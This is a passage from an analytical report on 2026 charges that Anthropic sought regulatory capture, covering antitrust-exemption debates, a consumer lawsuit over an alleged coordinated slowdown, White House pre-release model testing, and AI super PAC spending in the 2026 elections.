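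Sacks's objection in October was narrower. By then Anthropic's draft bill was circulating in Congress. It applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs in training. Sacks wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But he also said that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Anthropic says it wants that limit too, so on those ideas at least, the two disagree about where to set the threshold.

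### Senators, investors and rival companies

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the charge at a Judiciary Committee hearing on 15 September. He mocked AI chief executives for warning of disaster in order to "lock in our monopoly status and prevent any innovators from challenging us". He said that if they were about to destroy the world, they should stop. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reposts the Politico item that reported the remarks. Cruz did not name Anthropic, but he spoke within days of Amodei's proposal.

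Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio did name the company, but accused it of something else. On 5 October he wrote to Amodei to criticise an "alarmist approach" to AI shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. He asked how Amodei could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that the product might lead to their extinction, according to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026). He cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI would go "really, really badly", and an estimate by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%.

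Moreno's complaint does not fit easily with the charge of regulatory capture. Critics such as Sacks think Anthropic frightens people because it profits from the rules that follow. Moreno thinks the warnings spread panic and are hard to reconcile with selling shares. Both could be true if Anthropic gained more from regulation than it lost in investors' confidence. But evidence that Anthropic is alarmist would not show that it wants to exclude competitors.

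The investor Gavin Baker made a more personal accusation in August, also on the All-In podcast. He said people he trusted had told him that Amodei believed Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it. Baker's account is second-hand, and even if Amodei did expect Anthropic to dominate, that would not prove a plan to achieve it through regulation.

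In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic has a commercial motive, because unless its revenue keeps accelerating, it needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly", a market that a few companies dominate. Anthropic does have an interest in weak competition, as most companies do. But its annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Kahn. It grew that much without the federal rules it was asking for. Doescher's argument is therefore about what Anthropic may need later, when growth slows.

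Some rival companies have campaigned against limits on open models without making accusations about motive. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reported that the Canadian developer had signed an open letter opposing such limits with several Silicon Valley companies. The signatories agreed with Amodei that distillation, or training one model on another's output, could be a form of misappropriation. They wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address it, rather than restrictions on open models. Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", which he thinks could bring Chinese models almost level with American ones.

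These critics have interests too. Cohere releases open models, and investors in AI startups, such as Leading the Future's backer Andreessen Horowitz, gain if regulation stays light. Having an interest does not make either the critics' economic argument or Anthropic's security warnings wrong.

### The proposed antitrust exemption

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a competitor about a security flaw is unlikely to break this law, but an agreement to develop or release products more slowly might, because it limits what customers can buy.

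Anthropic's requests have moved from general safety cooperation towards a coordinated slowdown. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier request by Anthropic for official guidance on what safety coordination "current antitrust laws" allowed. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company was raising the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in AI development, which antitrust law might prevent. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged the legal problem and said it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them.

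Some senators had taken up the idea before the September essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. After the essay, the companies seemed to want a broader one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is a lasting protection against competitors.

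An antitrust exemption that let the leading companies agree to slow down would not by itself hold back smaller ones, which could carry on and catch up. This was presumably why Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was most worried about combining an exemption with new regulation, which could stop anyone from overtaking the leaders while they slowed down. He said on 15 September that companies asking for both wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His commission enforces antitrust law, so his suspicion carries some weight, but he did not say which of the proposed rules would act as a barrier.

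Anthropic could want both a slowdown and rules that bind its competitors without aiming to protect its market. If advanced AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, a slowdown that covered only some developers would fail, because those who carried on would still create the danger. One sign that the rules were meant to protect Anthropic's market would be that they also covered companies whose models pose little danger.

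Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who was concerned about collusion, said at the same hearing as Cruz that he would never consent to exempting three or four of the most powerful companies in history from antitrust law. Opposition also came from outside the Republican Party's leadership on AI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in the Washington Monthly, called the request "a ruse" and proposed another structure for safety talks. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, used *AI & Antitrust* (2026) to ask contributors whether any exemption was necessary. One answer it offered them was that existing law could already be used to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from other agreements. If so, Anthropic's earlier request for guidance would have been enough, at least for sharing safety information.

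### The lawsuit over a coordinated slowdown

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

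The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened in public on 12 September. Amodei published his essay that day, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who head the other companies' AI work, each responded in agreement the same day. The plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government support.

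To win, the plaintiffs must prove there was an agreement. Competitors do not break the law just by holding the same opinion, and public support for a proposal may not amount to a commitment to act on it. Still, the lawsuit makes it harder to dismiss the companies' legal worries as a pretence. Sacks had told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", and within a week customers sued them over an alleged agreement of a similar kind.

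The antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic and three other companies does not support the charge about smaller rivals, because the alleged victims are customers, who would get slower improvements for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

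Even if Anthropic's critics are right about its motives, donating $40 million to argue for new laws would probably not violate antitrust law. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court protected a publicity campaign by railways that wanted laws harmful to the trucking industry.

### Anthropic's reply

When Anthropic announced the first donation, it called for more scrutiny of itself and denied that the policies it supported were an attempt to hold back "smaller or less well-resourced developers". For example, it wanted transparency rules to apply only to companies developing the most powerful models.

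Amodei gave a fuller answer in August, in a post on X responding to Baker. He said that Silicon Valley libertarians tended to see all regulation as capture and people elsewhere as a check on corporate power, but that both views were too simple and the effect depended on what a rule contained. According to Kahn, Amodei said Anthropic tried "very hard" to make proposals that would slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training, and others applied only to the most advanced models.

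The simplest version of the charge fails if a bill does exempt small companies. In the illustration above, the startup pays nothing, while the large developer bears a cost and gains nothing in return. The companies still covered are also unlikely to be poor. Amodei argued in the same post that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit, so the audit is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

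Kahn defended regulation more generally by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules. He accepted that large chains probably find it easier to comply. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But a restaurant is much cheaper to open than an AI company, and a rule that removes one competitor reduces competition more in a market with only a few serious ones.

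The reply is weaker for mid-sized companies. The mid-sized developer in the illustration has outgrown the exemption, and it spends 50 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the large developer does. If the threshold is a fixed amount of computing, more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper, even if their models are no longer near the frontier. This is why the word "eventually" matters in Sacks's October post. Congress could meet the objection by updating the threshold regularly.

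*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation in November and steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. These steps partly answer the demand that the company restrain itself before asking for laws, but they did not win over many critics. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Exemptions for small companies also do little to address the concern over open models. A startup that builds on someone else's free model could be exempt from every rule and still suffer if regulation stopped the original developer from releasing it. That developer might be a very large company. Erickson named Meta as the competitor with the most to lose from a federal approval process, because of its open models. Amodei has said he wants "rules of the road" that leave room for open-weight models while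 dealing with their particular risks. His position is vaguer than a revenue exemption, but it matters more to a startup that depends on a downloaded model.

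## The objection that a regulated company should not help write its own rules

David Sacks and Ted Cruz object that Anthropic wants too much regulation. Watchdog groups and several Democratic senators, by contrast, want strict rules for AI, often for the same reasons as Anthropic, but they do not trust a developer's money or drafting to produce them.

The objection applies even to a company that sincerely wants regulation. Such a company still knows which duties it could meet easily and which would delay its next product, and it will probably find the easy ones more reasonable. Lawmakers reviewing its proposal cannot easily spot a duty that it left out. Donations can have a similar effect. An advocacy group that hopes for another gift has a reason not to campaign for rules its donor dislikes, even if the donor never asks it to hold back.

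### The watchdogs' case

Issue One, a nonprofit that works to reduce the influence of money in politics, made the general argument in July in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), which accused powerful corporations of "buying their way into the room and rewriting the rules". Most of its examples were about Meta. The White House gave Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a seat on an AI advisory council, and later intervened to spare him from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety. Meta also tried to add legal immunity for its industry to a child safety bill.

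These examples are serious, but none of them involves Anthropic, which appears in the analysis only as one of the companies with large lobbying budgets. Meta's conduct is weak evidence of what Anthropic does with its access, because Meta wanted protection from lawsuits, while Anthropic publicly asks for new obligations.

In October, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), which investigates the federal government, published a similar analysis that grouped Anthropic with OpenAI and Nvidia. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that warns the public about advanced AI, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is an exaggeration, because Anthropic had by then given $40 million to the side that supports regulation, and POGO noted that some companies favour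 more oversight. If Steinhauser meant that most of the money opposes regulation, he was agreeing with Anthropic's reason for donating.

### The coalition letter of 16 September

A coalition of 20 organisations and five individuals made more precise demands in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group known as ARI (2026). The signatories included Issue One, the Alliance for Secure AI, Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies. They cited that summer's incidents involving AI agents, and whistleblowers' accounts, as evidence that advanced AI posed catastrophic risks. They asked for three things as a minimum:

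- mandatory, enforceable safety standards that the government sets, rather than AI companies;
- mandatory, independent evaluations of advanced models, including before a company uses them internally;
- a federal floor that leaves states free to pass stricter laws.

Much of what these demands cover is also in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework. The two sides differ more clearly on state laws. In February, Anthropic left room for Congress to preempt state laws if it passed something stronger, whereas the coalition wants states to keep the right to pass stricter laws whatever Congress passes.

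Only Congress can pass a federal law, whoever drafts it, but a binding law can still let companies set their own standards. It might, for instance, require each developer to write its own safety plan and penalise it for breaking that plan. A developer with a weak plan could easily obey such a law. The signatories, who demanded that government set the standards, objected to companies having the final say on what counts as safe. They did not name Anthropic or ask lawmakers to refuse advice from companies.

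Their remedy has a weakness, because a government body can also lose its independence. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. If politicians can influence the tests, moving control from companies to the government replaces one conflict of interest with another. Congress could reduce the risk by legally protecting the testing body from both companies and politicians.

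### The May plan to test models before release

The critics' most specific example of company influence is a plan to let the federal government test AI models before release. In early May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House was weighing an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Officials had already briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to have early access to models but no power to block their release.

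Other groups wanted a tougher system. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), dated 11 May, urged President Trump to move on from "voluntary, developer-led oversight". A week later, the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reported that more than 60 of Trump's allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had asked for mandatory review.

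Trump planned to sign an order later that month, and the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch. It cancelled the ceremony with about three hours' notice, according to Lawfare. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

The leaked text already made participation voluntary. PPC Land reported that developers could choose to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Gizmodo quoted a clause stating that the order did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On 2 June, Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* (Lowell and Zeff, 2026) reports that the revision cut the period to 30 days and made few other substantive changes.

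### What Warren and Blumenthal allege

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts criticised the order within days, calling its review process "entirely optional" in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). On 28 September, she and Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut asked the Treasury to explain why the testing was secret and voluntary. In early October they wrote again, to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, accusing the administration of "accommodating the interests of Big Tech CEOs", according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

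Their October letter describes an earlier and much stricter draft, according to Li Dan, in *共和党斥AI危险论*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The senators say that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, wrote it in May. The plan would have changed as follows:

| Version | Compulsory? | Time before general release | Evidence |
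|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Director's draft, May | Yes, with a power to block models | 60 days of government evaluation, then 75 days of testing by limited users | The senators' letter |
| Draft that Trump declined to sign, May | No | Up to 90 days of government access | Leaked text |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | No | Up to 30 days of government access | Published text |

The senators say the administration narrowed the plan and made it voluntary after executives at companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. They also say the later cut from 90 days to 30 followed complaints to Trump from Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

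The leaked and signed texts document only the cut from 90 days to 30. The evidence for the change from compulsory to voluntary, which would have come earlier, is the letter, in which the senators relied on press reports for the executives' objections. The three companies were briefed, so they had the opportunity to object, but this does not show that their objections changed the plan, particularly since some officials already opposed a power to block models.

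Accounts of Zuckerberg's and Musk's role conflict. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from the two men and Sacks had persuaded Trump not to sign, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Musk called this false and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Tech companies had also reportedly lobbied to reduce the 90 days to 14. If so, the final 30 days was a compromise that gave them most of the reduction they wanted.

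If Anthropic did oppose the May draft, that would be embarrassing, because the draft reportedly contained a power to block models that the company's own framework called for in June. But Li does not say which part the executives objected to. They may have opposed mandatory review altogether, or only a 135-day process. They may also have doubted that the president could order mandatory review without a new law. In that case, Anthropic could still have sincerely wanted such a law.

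The allegation is also hard to reconcile with the charge that Anthropic wants rules to hold back smaller rivals. Delays in approval hurt startups most, so a company that wanted to hold them back had good reason to welcome the draft's compulsory wait of four and a half months. If Anthropic helped block the draft, that would suggest the company cared more about its own release schedule than about keeping rivals out.

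The two senators asked for records that could settle much of this: the successive drafts, the officials' communications with companies, and the replies to a 31-question survey that the National Cyber Director's office had reportedly sent to the industry. They set a deadline of 19 October. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, and the power to subpoena, from 3 January 2027. A committee could then subpoena the records, which the two senators had no power to do themselves.

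### The companies' edits to a secret framework

The evidence of company influence is better for the period after Trump signed the order. The order required agencies to write the detailed testing framework by 1 August. Before the deadline, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that the three submitted their edits jointly. The administration then finished the framework but did not publish it.

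The White House said it was consulting "many more" companies than those three. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic at a closed meeting on 4 August, according to Fortune (2026). But Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that has read the framework can prepare for the government's tests without having to guess what they involve, as other companies must.

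In August, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand called the administration's handling of AI models "ad hoc and unpredictable" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). On 9 September, another coalition asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 6 October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

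This is a strong case for the critics, though it does not show that Anthropic weakened anything. The company may have asked for tougher tests, but nobody outside the process can check without the draft, the edits and the final text. The secrecy was the administration's decision, but Anthropic could presumably have published a summary of its requests without revealing anything sensitive about its models.

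### Whether Congress needs the companies' knowledge

A natural reply is that lawmakers cannot write good rules without help from the people who build the models. Developers do know things that nobody else does. Anthropic learned what Mythos Preview could do before any official did, and a legislator who doesn't understand how researchers test models could easily require a useless test.

But lawmakers can use this knowledge without letting a company draft the rules. They can call its staff to testify or send it written questions, as the National Cyber Director's office reportedly did. They can also write the law first and ask for comments afterward. Roll Call (2026) noted in June that Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill for mandatory evaluations run by the Energy Department. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview itself, which shows that a government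 can build some of this expertise.

Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a US federal standards agency similar access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. Mandatory independent evaluation would address both gaps if the evaluators published their results, and it would make Congress less dependent on what companies chose to tell it.

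A company's draft can still be useful if everyone can see it. Sacks could attack the computing threshold in Anthropic's draft bill because he knew what it was, and safety advocates have objected to other clauses. Neither side could criticize the edits to the White House framework in this way.

### Whether silence would leave the field to opponents

Anthropic's other defence is that the opponents of regulation were already spending far more. This was true in February, when Leading the Future had raised over six times what Anthropic gave. If Anthropic had given nothing, the companies and investors who want lighter rules would have kept spending. The watchdogs have not explained who would have replaced Anthropic's money, although most of Public First Action's funds came from other donors.

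The imbalance is a good reason to give money to advocates, but it has little to do with who drafts the rules. Anthropic could have funded groups that favour regulation and left the drafting to them, or backed bills that legislators had written, as it did with several state transparency laws. An advocacy group would be freer to disagree with Anthropic if the company promised several years of funding with no conditions on the group's policy positions.

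Other groups also pushed for AI oversight. In May, ARI and Trump's conservative allies were asking for stronger oversight, and after Trump signed the order, the Alliance for Secure AI called on Congress to make the review compulsory, according to California Insider. These groups had little success on their own. At a White House event with AI executives on 29 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). This gives some support to Anthropic's view that good arguments need financial backing.

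However, the defence would fail for the May draft if the senators are right about it, because Anthropic would have used its access to argue against a compulsory review while independent groups were asking for one.

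## Whether the money reached elections

Anthropic says its $40 million cannot influence any candidate's election. Federal records are consistent with this if it means that none of the company's dollars pay for campaigning. If it also means that the gifts did not change how any race went, it is much harder to establish, because Public First Action was spending other donors' money on elections at the same time.

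### How a restricted gift can free other money

A restriction like Anthropic's requires the recipient to spend the gift on permitted work, but it does not control the rest of the recipient's budget. Because money is fungible, the recipient can use the gift for work it had already planned and move its own money elsewhere.

A hypothetical nonprofit has $40 million from other donors and plans to spend $30 million on public education and $10 million on elections. A company then gives it $10 million for education only.

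| | Without the gift | The gift adds to education | The gift replaces other money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | $30 million | $40 million | $30 million |
| Elections | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |

The nonprofit keeps its promise in both cases, and its accounts show no company money spent on campaigns. But its election spending has doubled in the last column.

Donors other than Anthropic had given Public First Action more than $60 million by 30 June. That could have covered about two and a half times the roughly $24.3 million the group had passed to its three super PACs by the end of September. Anthropic itself is not on any of the super PACs' lists of top donors.

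The group also did not need Anthropic's money to keep its political work below half of its spending, because the other donors had given enough to cover the $24.3 million of political work and a larger amount of education and lobbying.

It is harder to tell whether the gift replaced money that the group would otherwise have spent on education. The timing is some evidence that it did. Anthropic announced its donation on 12 February, and Citation Needed lists about $5.5 million in large contributions to the super PACs between 17 and 24 February, the same amount that Transformer traced to Public First Action in the spring. An organisation only a few months old could give away $5.5 million more easily if it had $20 million for its other work. But the first big race was already under way, and the group might have made the contributions without Anthropic's gift.

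The argument is weaker for the summer and autumn. After all transfers through the end of September, more than $35 million of other donors' money was left for other purposes. Public First Action could have used some of that to buy more election advertising if it had wanted to, so freeing up more money would not necessarily have increased election spending. Anthropic's second donation also came four weeks after the network's most expensive contest ended.

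Anthropic could have reduced the doubt by requiring the group to spend as much on education from other sources as it had already planned. That would have made it much harder for the group to replace that money with the gift.

### What the three super PACs received and spent

Independent expenditures are a super PAC's own spending to support or oppose a candidate. The figures below come from Transformer's tracker, including its page *Defending Our Values PAC*.

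| Super PAC | Raised by 30 September | Of which from Public First Action | Independent expenditures by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (supports Democrats) | $20.74 million | $15.40 million | $18.49 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC (supports Republicans) | $8.41 million | $7.94 million | $7.88 million |
| Public First PAC (supports both) | $4.91 million | $1.00 million | None |

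The amounts the three committees raised add up to more than the network had, because Public First PAC passed most of its money to the other two. Excluding those transfers, the committees raised about $29.7 million, about 82% of it from Public First Action.

The two active committees spent about $26.4 million on races. More than half went to one candidate, Alex Bores of New York.

### Gifts from Amodei and other Anthropic employees

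Several Anthropic employees gave their own money directly to the super PACs. Dario Amodei gave his $1 million to Public First PAC on 4 May. The next largest employee gift was $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff. Shauna Kravec gave $500,000, Jan Leike $400,000 and Nicholas Joseph $250,000. Leike and Lofgren also gave a combined $205,000 to the network's other committees, which brings the total from Anthropic employees to about $3.36 million.

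These gifts are easy to mistake for company money because federal filings record each donor's employer, and trackers use it to sort the donors. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes matching individual donors to AI companies this way. Citation Needed lists "Anthropic PBC $3,154,900", which is the sum of six employees' personal gifts to Public First PAC.

The employees' money did reach elections. Lofgren, Leike, Joseph and Kravec gave a total of about $2.15 million to Public First PAC between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June, eleven days before the primary, the committee sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was spending most of its money on Bores.

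By the end of September, Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported receiving $4.05 million from Public First PAC, and Defending Our Values PAC had reported receiving $300,000. Transformer's page on Public First PAC lists only the $2 million transfer, but the committee's total spending of $4.43 million is consistent with the PACs' figures. If those figures are right, at least $2.6 million of the money passed on must have come from Anthropic employees, because the committee had raised only about $1.76 million from everyone else.

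New York's voters could not have learned about these gifts from the committee's filings before they voted. Public First (2026) submitted its report for April to June on 15 July, 22 days after the primary.

So Anthropic's chief executive and senior staff helped to pay for an election campaign, but the company itself did not. The distinction matters legally, though it probably mattered less to Bores's opponents, who faced the same advertisements whoever paid for them.

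### The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was running for the Manhattan seat that Representative Jerry Nadler was leaving. He had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on the safety of advanced AI models, which made him an obvious person for Leading the Future to target and Public First Action to defend.

Leading the Future entered the race first and by 19 February had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages attacking Bores, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC entered that week with $450,000 in support of him, less than half as much.

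By the primary on 23 June, spending for Bores had overtaken spending against him. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting him, about 33 times its opening amount. Transformer's *Think Big* puts the spending against him at $8.16 million, all by Leading the Future's Democratic arm. Citation Needed's October count of the money for Bores was $13.2 million, while Fortune (2026) gave $19 million for all the super PACs that favoured AI safety, a wider group than the Public First network. Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that outside groups of every kind spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

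Bores lost anyway. Micah Lasher, who had no large AI donor behind him, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

Leading the Future had defeated its target, Bores, but gained little on policy because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and then promised to pursue the same AI agenda. Public First Action had spent nothing to elect Lasher, but he agreed with it. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Fortune that Public First Action had still failed to win the bragging rights it wanted.

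The result does not show how many votes either side's money moved. Bores might have finished much further behind without the $15 million, or much further ahead if neither network had spent money on the race. The side that spent more lost, so outspending the other side does not guarantee a win.

The primary loss did not obviously hurt Public First Action's fundraising. A week after the primary, the group said it had raised $20 million in ten days. Axios reported that the group's organisers credited a backlash against the super PACs attacking candidates who favour regulation. The ten days began just before the primary, so some donors may have been trying to help Bores win.

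### Blackburn, Ricketts and a House seat in Florida

The network spent far less on most of its other races. In February, Public First Action was already running advertisements for two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, according to Quartz.

The FEC's figures cover only federal races, so support for Blackburn's campaign for governor does not appear in the super PAC totals. Leading the Future also funded a committee backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported, and that spending is missing too. The federal totals therefore understate what both networks spent on politics.

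Defending Our Values PAC spent $262,625 on Ricketts during the primary for his Senate re-election. In November he beat the independent Dan Osborn by 50.3% to 43.7%, a closer result than expected. Public First deserves little of the credit, because Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, spent about $13.5 million against Osborn in the general election, roughly 50 times as much.

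In Florida's 25th district, the two AI networks backed opposing candidates. Defending Our Values PAC spent $857,426 supporting Scott Singer, a Republican, and $740,265 opposing Daniel Franzese, another Republican. Singer became the nominee and faced the Democratic representative, Jared Moskowitz. Leading the Future's Think Big spent about $260,000 supporting Moskowitz, who won 51.5% to 46.4%.

Citation Needed reported in late October that Public First had spent $857,400 on Singer, and that total did not change afterward. The network had spent money to influence the choice of Republican nominee but apparently added nothing in the last days of a close general election.

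### Leading the Future's receipts and spending

Leading the Future's headline totals include money raised outside its super PACs. It said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The $125 million it announced earlier also included affiliated nonprofits, NOTUS reported. Federal filings account for only about $76 million to $81 million, depending on how transfers within the network are counted. Some of the difference may be money that its nonprofit, Build American AI, raised without naming the donors.

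Four people gave almost all of the visible money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Together they gave $75 million of the $75.5 million that the lead committee had received by the end of March, according to Transformer.

| | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
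|---|---|---|
| Total the group says it raised, including nonprofits | More than $80 million by 30 June | More than $140 million by April |
| Raised by super PACs, from filings | About $29.7 million by 30 September | About $76–81 million |
| Independent expenditures on federal races | About $26.4 million | $37.6 million |
| Of which on Bores | $15.0 million for | $8.2 million against |

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports that the network spent $37.6 million across 50 races. Half of the money supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats, and the rest was spent opposing Democrats, almost all of it against Bores.

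These totals weaken the argument, at least for the second donation, that Anthropic had to give because the other side was far richer. By then Public First Action's network had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future on the biggest race of the year. Leading the Future still had more money, but the gap had narrowed since February.

Leading the Future also became reluctant to spend. It finished June with $31.5 million in its main committee after sending $10 million to each of its two arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By 26 October the whole network had $34 million in cash and had put only $7.4 million into general election races. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network ended the cycle with just over $20 million left.

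Both networks had concentrated their spending on the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that they had spent $50.7 million on those races, and that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. But the pattern may also partly reflect ordinary campaign strategy, because spending has more effect in a primary, where fewer people vote and the candidates share a party label.

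### The November results

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other general election candidate. Citation Needed puts its support for her at $5.2 million, including primary spending. About $2.5 million came from Building the Future, a committee in favour of data centres that began advertising in mid-October. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. The money may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews that line of attack. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

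Sataua's article and White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) report other notable results. The table combines them with the spending figures above. Some of the amounts include primary spending.

| Race | Network | Position and amount | Outcome for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | For Darline Graham (R), $5.2 million | Lost |
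| Montana 1st | Leading the Future | For Aaron Flint (R), $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout (R), $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz (D), $260,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th | Public First | For Scott Singer (R), $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First | For Rhett Marques (R), $960,000 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First | Against Gabe Evans (R), $599,000 | Won |
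| Nebraska Senate | Public First | For Pete Ricketts (R), $263,000 | Won |

Public First did slightly better, succeeding in two of four attempts compared with one in four. It called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan.

Party affiliation explains these results better than AI money does. The Democrat won all six contests between a Republican and a Democrat, regardless of which network had taken that side, on a night when Democrats were winning control of both chambers of Congress. Public First lost in Alabama, where it had backed a Republican in a district redrawn to favor his party, and succeeded in Colorado, where it had opposed a Republican. The results are therefore weak evidence that voters rejected one AI policy and chose the other.

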